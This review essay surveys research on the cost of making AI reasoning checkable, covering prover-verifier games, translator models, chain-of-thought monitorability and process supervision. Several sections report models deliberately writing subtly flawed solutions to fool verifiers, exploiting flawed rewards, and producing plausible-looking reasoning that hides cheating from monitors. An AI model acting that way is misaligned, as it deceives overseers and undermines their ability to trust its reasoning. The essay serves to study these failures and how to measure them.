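Practice and fatigue may both have affected the pilot. If judges improved with practice over the month, the real decline would be steeper than the one in the data. Fatigue could have made them do worse on later rounds, producing a decline even if the solutions were no harder to fault. The pilot can't separate these effects.

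A check that didn't depend on the judges gives some support to the idea that the flaws became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The lowest-rated portion continued to score very badly, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw, but the average rating rose over the rounds, meaning the rest of the solution was increasingly sound.

In round 1 the sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father follows the right method but claims that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3 the sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a judge who checks only the arithmetic would pass it.

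Another round 3 solution concerns two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy 3 and pay $75 each. The solution miscalculates the division as 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and charges them $100 each. The rounding makes the error easy to miss. A different round 3 solution that also scored highly with the verifier makes a more obvious error, giving November 11 days.

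The small verifiers did become harder to fool, and the evidence for that is better. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new provers trained only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards, so that sharing a network with the helpful prover could not hold the attackers back. Against verifiers 1/100 the size of the prover, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. Against verifiers 1/1,000 the size, the ratio in the main run, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4. The researchers point out that these tests are far from complete, since no simple method can try every sneaky prover.

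Even if the verifier is hard to fool, people may not be. The game also produces a model that can write subtly wrong solutions on request, and people may have found these harder to catch as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this sneaky prover to train other models to find mistakes.

### The price in computing

Under Leike's conversion, from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the tax is 100%, or one extra solution per problem, if the solver's attempts are independent and the selector is perfect. The game-trained solver is right 60% of the time, so two attempts both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. A second attempt therefore raises its accuracy to 84%, above the other solver's 80%.

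The tax could be lower, at 40%, if the selector can also tell when the first solution is wrong, because the solver then needs a second attempt on only 40% of the problems. Both tax figures assume independent attempts and a perfect selector, and the experiment had neither.

For about a third of the problems in each round, the solver's 128 attempts were either all right or all wrong, so a second attempt at one of those problems almost never changes the outcome. If the solver always gets a sixth of the problems right and another sixth wrong, it must average 65% on the rest to reach 60% overall. Two attempts with a perfect selector then solve about 75% of the problems, and no other split of that third between always right and always wrong raises this above 77%.

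The solver in this example needs three attempts per problem to reach 80% accuracy, a tax of 200%. The tax falls to about 65% if the solver can stop as soon as the selector passes a solution. Both figures are optimistic because the example gives the solver the same 65% chance on every problem in the middle group. If some are harder than others, repeated attempts help less. In the extreme case, where the solver always fails on the entire third, its accuracy can never exceed 67%.

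An imperfect selector lowers accuracy further. If a solver makes two independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right, both are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the selector picks the right answer in 80% of the cases where only one is right, the solver's accuracy is 36% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 74%. The selector would have to pick correctly in about 92% of those cases for the solver to reach 80%.

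Kirchner and colleagues similarly gave each verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and recorded how often its top choice was right. The verifiers improved over the rounds but still made mistakes. The test excluded problems for which the prover couldn't supply enough solutions of both kinds, including those where choosing among attempts can't help.

### Caveats about the size of the tax

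The solver had to reason in the same text that it presented as its solution, so Kirchner and colleagues say that their measurement of the accuracy loss "may be overly pessimistic". Kim and Lee add that the lack of any reasoning before the proof may have been a main cause of the loss. On this view, the solver lost 20 points because its reasoning had to be legible, and it might lose fewer if only its account of the answer had to be.

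The accuracy loss was even larger in Kim and Lee's version of the single-prover game, where the game-trained solver was right 22.3% of the time, against 57.0% for a solver trained only for correctness. They used much smaller models and a somewhat different procedure, so this is weak evidence about the size of OpenAI's loss, but it suggests that the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

Developers might also have matched the game's accuracy and legibility by stopping the correctness-only solver's training early. That solver must have passed through 60% accuracy on its way to 80%, and its solutions may still have been fairly readable then. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped it at a less accurate but more legible point, although they knew of no principled way to choose one. Showing judges solutions from both solvers at equal accuracy would directly test whether the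 game improved legibility more than stopping early. One argument for the game is that its verifier provides a signal about readability during training, whereas a developer who wants to stop at the right moment would need people to judge solutions along the way.

The game-trained solver also had less training than the correctness-only solver, which trained for 8,000 steps. In the main run of the game, each round restarted from the initial weights and ended once the sneaky prover had caught up, so the game-trained solver had only the last round's steps to improve in. This could account for some of the missing accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap, because the researchers saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length.

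The researchers suspect that the helpful prover's accuracy fell late in training because the helpful and sneaky roles share one network. If they are right, part of the measured loss comes from teaching one model to play both roles, because the judges saw solutions from the last checkpoint of each round. Two separate networks might avoid that loss, but both would have to be trained.

This evidence all comes from one set of easy problems whose solutions follow fairly standard patterns. A small model can follow such solutions, and a solver doesn't give up much by writing them in the usual way. The loss of accuracy could be larger on harder mathematics, where finding an answer may involve long exploration and false starts, but the experiment didn't test this. Some of the synthetic problems may also have had wrong reference answers, although verifiers trained on them were about as accurate as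 verifiers trained on real ones. The starting model had seen some of the GSM8K training problems, which could have raised its accuracy and so changed what "half the gain" amounts to. But training went much the same way when the researchers repeated it from a model without the mathematical preparation.

Measuring the loss of accuracy also requires known answers, but people most want checkable solutions to problems whose answers they don't know. Kirchner and colleagues note another limit, which is that some judgements don't come with an argument anyone could check. For instance, people recognise faces easily but find it hard to explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person.

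## Solving first and writing the checkable version afterwards

In OpenAI's game, the prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, and it was less accurate than a solver trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, divide this work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it, so later training can't make it less accurate. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working, then writes a new solution for the verifier.

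### A game between translators

No one can expect a translator to repair the solver's mistakes, so Kim and Lee apply completeness only to right answers. They call a prover π checkable if some verifier v satisfies two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem x, if the answer in π(x) is right, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every possible solution z′, if the answer in z′ is wrong, then v(x, z′) = 0.

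A solver that is never right therefore meets the completeness condition automatically.

The translator also has to be faithful, which means its final answer matches the solver's, though its steps can differ.

One network plays two roles, as in OpenAI's game. The faithful translator, τ, argues for the solver's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The sneaky translator, τ′, argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the true answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The verifier's goal is the same as before. The translator's utility is

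½ × the average over x of [ r(v(x, τ(s)), F) + r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), W) ],

where s is the solver's solution and y is the true answer. F is 1 if the faithful translator's answer matches the solver's, and W is 1 if the sneaky translator's answer is wrong; otherwise each is 0. The function r meets the same conditions as in OpenAI's theorem, so a solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't.

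Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier moves first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and both conditions hold. Their proof follows OpenAI's but has to handle problems the solver gets wrong. On those problems the faithful translator, like the sneaky one, must argue for a wrong answer, and a sound verifier scores every such argument 0. The faithful translator still does best by keeping the solver's answer, because changing it would break faithfulness and earn a lower reward.

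At such an equilibrium, the verifier accepts all of the solver's right answers and rejects all of its wrong ones. The translation of a wrong answer is still written to convince, so a user with an imperfect verifier may be worse off with it than with the solver's original solution.

### The reward for translating a wrong answer

The theorem's reward increases with the verifier's score even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee changed this for training. For each solver solution and role, the translator writes four translations. The training program puts the verifier's scores on an unbounded scale, subtracts the average of the four and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result v′. The reward is then:

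- −2 if the translation doesn't fit its role;
- −2 if it fits but v′ is zero or below;
- v′ if it fits, v′ is positive, and either the role is sneaky or the solver was right;
- −v′ if it fits, v′ is positive, the role is faithful and the solver was wrong.

The minus sign in the last case discourages very convincing translations of wrong answers. As printed, though, the formula does this only partly. With four translations, v′ can never exceed about 1.73, so the penalty for a convincing translation is always milder than the flat −2 for an unconvincing one.

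Suppose the verifier scores four faithful translations of the same wrong solution at 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their v′ values are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and their rewards are −1.26, −0.63, −2 and −2. The average reward is about −1.5, so training makes the two convincing translations more likely, especially the mildly convincing one, and the two unconvincing ones less likely. The unconvincing translations would serve a user best, but they get the lowest reward.

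The verifier's training works against this effect, because each new verifier is trained to give low scores to faithful translations of wrong answers. Kim and Lee don't report how often this succeeds.

### One problem's difference in accuracy

The solver and the translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, a model about a fifth that size. Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators. They ran eight rounds of the game and measured accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

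| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's game | 22.3% |

The translator lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or one problem out of 1,024. Its answers matched the solver's on 99.8% of the problems, all but about two.

This result was likely because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells the model to end with it. The 99.8% figure still shows that training against the verifier didn't teach the translator to change the solver's answers, but it doesn't measure whether the new text is easier to check.

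The evidence on that is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to catch up with the faithful one in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. They saw limited improvement in an early trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier. They acknowledge that they did no study with human judges, and they don't report the share of right and wrong translations that the final verifier accepted.

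Those shares matter because the solver is wrong on 43% of the problems. If a judge erred on 15% of both right and wrong translations, it would accept about 48 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 problems, so 12% of accepted answers would be wrong. With a 30% error rate, about 24% would be wrong.

The comparison with OpenAI's game is also weak. Kim and Lee's version of that game achieved only 27% of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment. They changed the verifier's loss, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the prompts and the scaling of the reward, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They made some of these changes because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores within eight passes through the data.

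The experiment's design also put the ordinary game at a disadvantage. Its prover went back to the 9.6% starting model each round, and that one network had to learn mathematics, clear writing and deception. The translator system kept a solver that had already been trained for correctness for eight passes. Starting the ordinary game from that trained solver would have made the comparison more even.

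Kim and Lee propose another comparison that the experiment lacks, an ordinary game in which the prover reasons in private before it writes the solution that the verifier sees. If that prover also reached 57%, the important step would be separating the reasoning from the graded text, and a single model could do both the reasoning and the writing. The experiment can't show whether the benefit comes from that separation or from having two models.

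The translator also needs extra computing every time someone uses the system. If the translation is as long as the solver's working, the system writes twice as much text, a tax of about 100% under Leike's conversion. This overhead is more predictable than that of drawing extra samples, which depends on a selector that can pick out the right one.

### The missing addition

Kim and Lee print a set of solutions to one test problem. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total, which is 42 + 126 = 168.

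The untrained solver stops at 126. The trained solver adds the two days and gets 168. Before the game, the faithful translator writes this solution in five numbered steps, including the addition. After eight rounds it writes two steps, giving 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, and then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

The sneaky translator's progress makes the omission more worrying. Before the game, its solution reaches 168, adds 42 a second time to get 210, and ends by remarking that the verifier is sure to be convinced. After eight rounds, it gives the same two steps as the faithful translator but states the wrong answer, 126, which follows more directly from the last line of working than the right answer does.

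A person can supply the missing addition in this problem only by working out what the question asks, which means solving the problem rather than checking the solution. The verifier may do the same, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve some grade-school problems. If so, its score does little to make the translator keep the step. This is a single sample, but Kim and Lee chose it to illustrate the improvement.

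Shorter text is easier to check only if it leaves out things the reader doesn't need. Roytburg and colleagues point out that the chain of thought "the answer is 5" would score perfectly on brevity but contain no reasoning. Among the 12 models they compared, Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest chains, averaging 686 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and ranked seventh on how well its partial chains helped weaker models finish the problem. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest, averaging 5,716 tokens, and ranked second. A judge with 45 seconds would probably rank Gemma's chains higher, so the best length depends on the reader.

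### What readable working costs

The translator does not change the solver's reasoning. Developers can instead train the solver to reason more readably, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language. Most of the interest in this comes from safety research, where a second model, called a monitor, reads the chain of thought for signs that the solver is cheating.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measured the cost of a reward for informative working. The reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a problem x, working z and final output o, they estimate it as

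log p(o given z and x) − log [ the average of p(o given z′ and x) over all the workings z′ in the group ],

where p is the solver's own probability of producing that output, and the group is 16 attempts at the same problem. If a solver's working makes its answer 90% likely and the 16 workings make it 30% likely on average, the estimate is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers divide this by the length of the output, multiply by one constant and cap the result at another.

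Their theory explains why such a reward might help. Let Y be what the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether the answer is a cheat, and let I be the information that the working carries about Y. Compared with reading only the problem, reading the working as well can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no gain. However, the reward increases the information that the working carries about the whole output, which is never less than I, so it may add information that has nothing to do with cheating.

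The researchers tested the reward in three settings where a solver could earn the task reward without doing the task properly. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and the prompt hinted at this. In a set of short Python exercises, the solver could pass by writing code that worked only for the two tests it could see. In the third setting, the solver had to restate a theorem in Lean and was rewarded if its statement compiled, even if the statement was trivial. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, and a model of the same size acted as the monitor.

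The table gives the share of outputs that were correct at the end of training.

| Reward in training | BigMath | Python | Lean statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed task reward | 0.6% | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Flawed reward and the monitor's approval | 1.4% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Flawed reward, approval and mutual information | 19.0% | 71.2% | 23.3% |
| Reward for correct outputs only | 23.6% | 78.3% | 34.1% |

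The mutual-information solver was 5 to 11 points less accurate than a solver rewarded for correct outputs. Readability may not explain the whole gap, because the mutual-information solver was also trained on the flawed reward. It was much more accurate than a solver trained on the flawed reward alone, because it cheated less. When a flawless reward isn't available, training a solver to show informative working might therefore increase its accuracy.

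For a cleaner test, the researchers added the mutual-information reward to the correct reward, without a monitor. This could lower accuracy on both the mathematics and the Python exercises, an effect they call an "alignment tax". Careful tuning of the two constants removed most of the loss. Tuning was harder with another solver, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its training was less stable, and its loss of accuracy appeared to be larger.

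They also measured a loss of accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The model scored 81.6% after training with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% after training with the task reward. The loss disappeared when the prompt described how the grading worked. With one description, the mutual-information model scored 91.3%. With another, it scored 90.0% and the task-reward model scored 89.8%. The 10-point loss could therefore be partly noise or depend on the prompt.

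Losing those 10 points also brought little benefit. An AI judge rated the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they accounted for the answer). The mutual-information model scored 3.94 for legibility and 3.81 for coverage, and the task-reward model scored 3.98 and 3.82. The task-reward model's chains were already about as readable as this scale can measure.

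The bonus formula may itself reduce accuracy. If all 16 attempts at a problem confidently reach the same answer, every working predicts that answer equally well and the estimate is zero. The bonus comes from problems where the attempts disagree, so a solver loses it by becoming reliably right. Anwar and colleagues found no evidence that solvers varied their outputs to earn the bonus, but they compared only models trained with this reward under different prompts.

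Solvers trained with this reward also used more compute. In the three main settings, their chains of thought were 1.5, 1.9 and 5.1 times as long as those of solvers trained on the correct reward. The longest were in the Lean setting, where the solver often drafted a statement in its chain of thought before committing to it. Different constants gave shorter chains in some runs, so the extra length isn't inevitable.

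### Readability without a reward for it

Solvers sometimes become easier to monitor when developers train them only for correctness. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small models during such training on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. They added hints to test problems and checked whether a monitor reading the chain of thought could tell when a hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected answers it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

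The score mostly rose during the first 300 training steps and then levelled off. With training on mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. It correlated weakly and inconsistently with accuracy on the tasks. For the smaller model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the correlation was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in code.

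This is evidence against any general law that a more capable solver must be harder to read. It doesn't measure a legibility tax, because the models were at different stages of training and nobody had trained them to be readable. Also, the score measures whether a monitor notices a hint, which a person might easily do even when the rest of the chain of thought is hard to follow.

Two of Xiong and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring the loss in performance. They trained the smaller model on mathematics with maximum response lengths of 4,096, 6,144 or 8,192 tokens. The longest limit gave slightly better performance than the shortest but lowered the average monitoring score from 0.36 to 0.29. A developer could give up a little performance for working that is easier to monitor and takes less computation to produce. Xiong and colleagues point out that *Monitoring Monitorability*, by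 Guan and colleagues (2025), had identified reasoning length as an important factor, but that work varied the length when the models were in use, not in training.

In the other experiment, they took models trained on everything except instruction-following and trained them for 600 more steps on instruction-following alone. The peak monitoring score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. This could reduce accuracy considerably, since the smaller model's performance fell substantially when it was trained only on instruction-following.

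### Keeping graders away from the working

The strongest argument for a separate translator is that rewarding a solver for working that looks good can make the working less honest. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, adding a reward for the monitor's approval reduced the monitor's accuracy at detecting cheating from 32% to 6% on BigMath and from 92% to 28% on the Python exercises. The solver still cheated on 97% of the BigMath problems. Its chains of thought read like real attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but it then gave an answer that exploited the checker.

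On the Python exercises, the AI judge gave these chains the maximum 4.0 for legibility but only 1.7 for coverage, so a person could follow every sentence and still not learn where the answer came from.

In Kim and Lee's system, the verifier's score affects only the translator. The solver isn't trained to please a reader, and a developer who suspects cheating can still inspect what it wrote while working.

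Leaving the solver's reasoning out of the reward isn't always enough for a monitor to catch cheating. When the solver trained only on the flawed task reward, the monitor was right just 32% of the time on BigMath and 16% on the Lean statements. The researchers' examples show solvers giving normal-looking reasoning and then cheating.

Rewarding the working does not always corrupt it. Anwar and colleagues also tried adding a third term to the flawed task reward and the reward for the monitor's approval. It rewarded the solver when the monitor's verdict was correct and penalised it when the verdict was wrong, so a solver that cheated and fooled the monitor still received the approval reward but was penalised as well. The monitor was about 94% accurate on both BigMath and the Python exercises. The solver's outputs were correct 25.6% and 79.3% of the time, against 23.6% and 78.3% for the solver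 trained on the correct reward, and these differences are within the variation between runs. Readable working apparently did not reduce the solver's accuracy there, but the method requires knowing which outputs are cheats, and a developer who knows that during training could simply refuse to reward them.

Larger solvers may be able to hide more of their reasoning without losing accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to solve simple equations while making the monitor predict failure. A model with 3 billion parameters did this by leaving out steps, but it needed those steps to solve the equations, and its accuracy dropped from almost 100% to about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. Small solvers may therefore write readable working partly because they have to, and that protection could weaken as solvers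 improve.

### Whether the translation shows how the solver reached its answer

A translation of a solution into checkable form can be clear and convincing while hiding how the solver reached the answer. *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying chains of thought, raises this problem with summaries, which it says help with skimming but "collapse provenance", so that a reader can't trace a claim back to its origin.

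A checkable version written afterwards may not show how the solver found its answer. For a mathematical proof, this may not matter, because a complete and valid argument establishes its conclusion even if the solver found it by guessing. Mathematicians routinely publish proofs that leave out the false starts. It does matter if the reader wants to know whether the solver cheated, or whether its method would work on the next problem. For example, a solver might learn to answer with negative numbers because the checker accepts them. Only its working could reveal this, and a translator could replace that working with plausible algebra.

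Kim and Lee prompt the faithful translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward compares only the final answers. Training therefore does not directly reward preserving the reasoning, but it does reward text that the verifier finds convincing.

People seem to prefer rewritten working. In a study reported in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought least interpretable, summarised and explained versions of them moderately interpretable, and correct traces generated by an algorithm most interpretable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that the raw chains took the most mental effort. The statistical tests compared the raw chains with the algorithm's traces, so they did not test the summaries' advantage over the raw chains. The ratings also don't show whether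 people became better at catching errors, which Kirchner and colleagues measured.

Many users already read something like a translation, because some companies' interfaces provide only summaries of their models' reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason.

The raw working may not show how the model reached its answer either. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' answers can stay the same when parts of their stated reasoning are removed or errors are deliberately added, and that models trained by reinforcement learning mention the hints they exploit less than half the time. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, models became easier to monitor as their answers attended less to the reasoning and more to the original problem. They warn that the reasoning could then be a plausible rationalisation. The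 mutual-information reward can't rule this out, since an explanation that a model writes after settling on an answer also predicts the answer well.

Readers can have both a readable translation and the original working. ReTrace keeps the solver's reasoning in its original order and groups it into phases, such as breaking down the problem or evaluating a candidate answer. In a study with 18 participants, this improved comprehension and reduced perceived workload compared with the raw text. A translator's output could similarly link each step to the part of the working it came from.

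Researchers could also test directly whether a translation follows the solver's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues change the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and check whether the final answer changes with it. The equivalent test for a translator would be to put an error into the middle of the solver's working and see whether it appears in the translation. Kim and Lee report no such test.

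## Rewarding each step: the claim of a negative tax

A translator writes the checkable version after the solver has finished. Developers can also reward the solver for each correct step, which is called process supervision. Before OpenAI ran its prover-verifier game, DeepMind compared process supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K's word problems in 2022, and OpenAI did so on harder mathematics in 2023. The OpenAI researchers concluded that process supervision was both safer and more accurate, which would make the tax negative.

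### Right answers with wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems the system gets wrong. The reasoning error is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. People measured the reasoning error by reading 200 right-answer solutions from each system.

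In one test problem, the solver must find how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A solver correctly worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, so an outcome reward would count the solution as a full success.

The solvers all started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. In the supervised variant, the solver learned to reproduce the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the solver learns from every step. In the final-answer variant, the solver saw only five worked examples, all in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer, and the cycle repeated.

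They also trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome scorer learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The step scorer learned from 1,560 solutions, in which people had marked the first major mistake, to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Either scorer could help choose among 96 finished solutions or supply the reward for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the outcome scorer picked the best of 96 whole solutions for the solver to learn from, while the step scorer picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn.

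The last column below is the product of the other two results, which gives the share of all problems with both a right answer and sound working.

| Solver's training | Chosen from 96 samples by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
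| Worked solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Worked solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |
| Reinforcement from outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement from outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement from step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

Training the solver on worked solutions instead of final answers reduced the final-answer error by only one or two points, but it cut the reasoning error from 19.8% to 11.4% under majority voting and from 12.4% to 4.4% with the outcome scorer. Someone who needs only the answer can therefore train on final answers and save a lot of labelling, since a final answer takes one to four tokens per problem and a worked solution takes hundreds. A teacher who wants to show pupils the working would do better with a solver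 trained on worked solutions.

The reasoning error rates are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. The large differences are probably real, but the five lowest rates are too close to rank.

The outcome scorer did surprisingly well at reducing reasoning errors, although its training labels didn't mark which steps were wrong. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. The step scorer also started as a copy of the outcome scorer and was then trained on rather few labels, so the two were likely to behave alike.

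Sound working may also make it easier to know when to trust the system. When the system with worked solutions and the step scorer declined the 30% of problems it was least sure of, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on the rest, or about a fifth. For the solver trained on final answers only, the error fell to about a third. The researchers suggest that a scorer can judge its confidence better when it can rely on the steps, but they did not test this.

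### How people labelled 800,000 steps

OpenAI's experiment used far more human labour. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked with models built on GPT-4 and with MATH, a set of problems much harder than GSM8K's. They first trained a solver to put each step on its own line, intending to teach it the format but no new mathematics.

People then read the solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward. A neutral step is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress, or is technically valid but slightly misleading. Any other step is negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer, which could clear up their misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution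 at its first negative step.

Labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions before they could start the main phase. During that phase, the researchers kept including such questions and removed people whose work deteriorated. The project collected 1,085,590 labels. After filtering, the published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

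The researchers picked solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since it must have misjudged at least one step in each. A random sample would have contained many obvious mistakes, which teach a scorer little. Because of this selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. The researchers retrained the scorer about ten times during the process. The prover-verifier game also trains a verifier on whatever fools it, but here the solver was not trained to fool the scorer.

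### From step scores to one choice

The step scorer gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct. Its score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities, which treats the solution as correct only if every step is. The system uses this score for best-of-n selection.

A small invented example shows what this adds. The problem is to solve 2(x + 3) = 16, and two solutions reach x = 5:

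- The sound solution halves both sides to get x + 3 = 8, then subtracts 3. If the scorer gives both steps 0.98, the solution scores about 0.96.
- The flawed solution multiplies out the bracket as 2x + 3 = 16, which should be 2x + 6. It then subtracts 3 from 16 and gets 10, which should be 13. The two mistakes cancel, so halving gives the right answer, 5. If the scorer gives the first step 0.05, the solution can't score above 0.05, whatever the other steps get.

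A program that checks final answers passes both solutions. An outcome scorer might still give the flawed one a low score, because careless algebra usually leads to a wrong answer. But if the flawed solution were in its training data, it would be labelled "correct", and training would push the scorer towards accepting that kind of working.

Lightman and colleagues point out that multiplying the step scores creates a slight bias against long solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67, while a five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and one doubtful step at 0.75 scores 0.69. Using the lowest step score instead would reverse the order, with 0.98 for the long solution and 0.75 for the short one. In practice the choice hardly affected accuracy on MATH, which stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whether the researchers used the product or the minimum, and whether they counted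 neutral steps as good or bad.

The scorer also made mistakes, such as accepting a wrong solution to the following problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour out of 30 possible swaps and answers 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

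### Accuracy on MATH and on newer exams

The researchers compared the step scorer with an outcome scorer and with majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no scorer. They had moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data, so they tested on the remaining 500, and the solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each. The conference version of the paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), gives the exact accuracies.

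To see whether the scorers worked on different material, the researchers also tested them on recent American exams, with 100 solutions per question. These were AP exams, which cover introductory university material for school pupils, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions. All appeared after the model's training text was collected.

| Test | Questions | Step scorer | Outcome scorer | Majority vote |
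|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the number of exam questions as 224, but the separate counts add up to 234.)

On MATH, the step scorer beat the outcome scorer by 5.8 points, or 29 of 500 problems. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome scorer became slightly less accurate as that number grew, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had, but the step scorer did not.

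The outcome scorer was a weak baseline on the exams, doing worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects. Its overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC questions. The step scorer beat both methods on every test, though it led voting by only two questions on AP Physics.

Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which step to blame. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the scorer learns very little from the fact that another attempt failed. Step labels show how much of the attempt was sound and where it went wrong.

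### The claim, and the solver that nobody trained

From these results, Lightman and colleagues concluded that "process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". They had called process supervision the safer method because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model may learn to exploit a reward based on outcomes. The results showed that it was also more accurate. The researchers added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain".

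The safety and accuracy halves of the claim involve different uses of the labels. The safety argument concerns a solver that learns to reason in ways people approve of, but the accuracy gain came from a scorer that chose among the outputs of a solver that had not been trained for correctness or sound steps. Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept the solver fixed and described training it by reinforcement learning as a natural next step. Because the solver wrote the same pool of solutions under every method, the experiment can't show whether a solver incurs a legibility tax when it learns to write sound steps.

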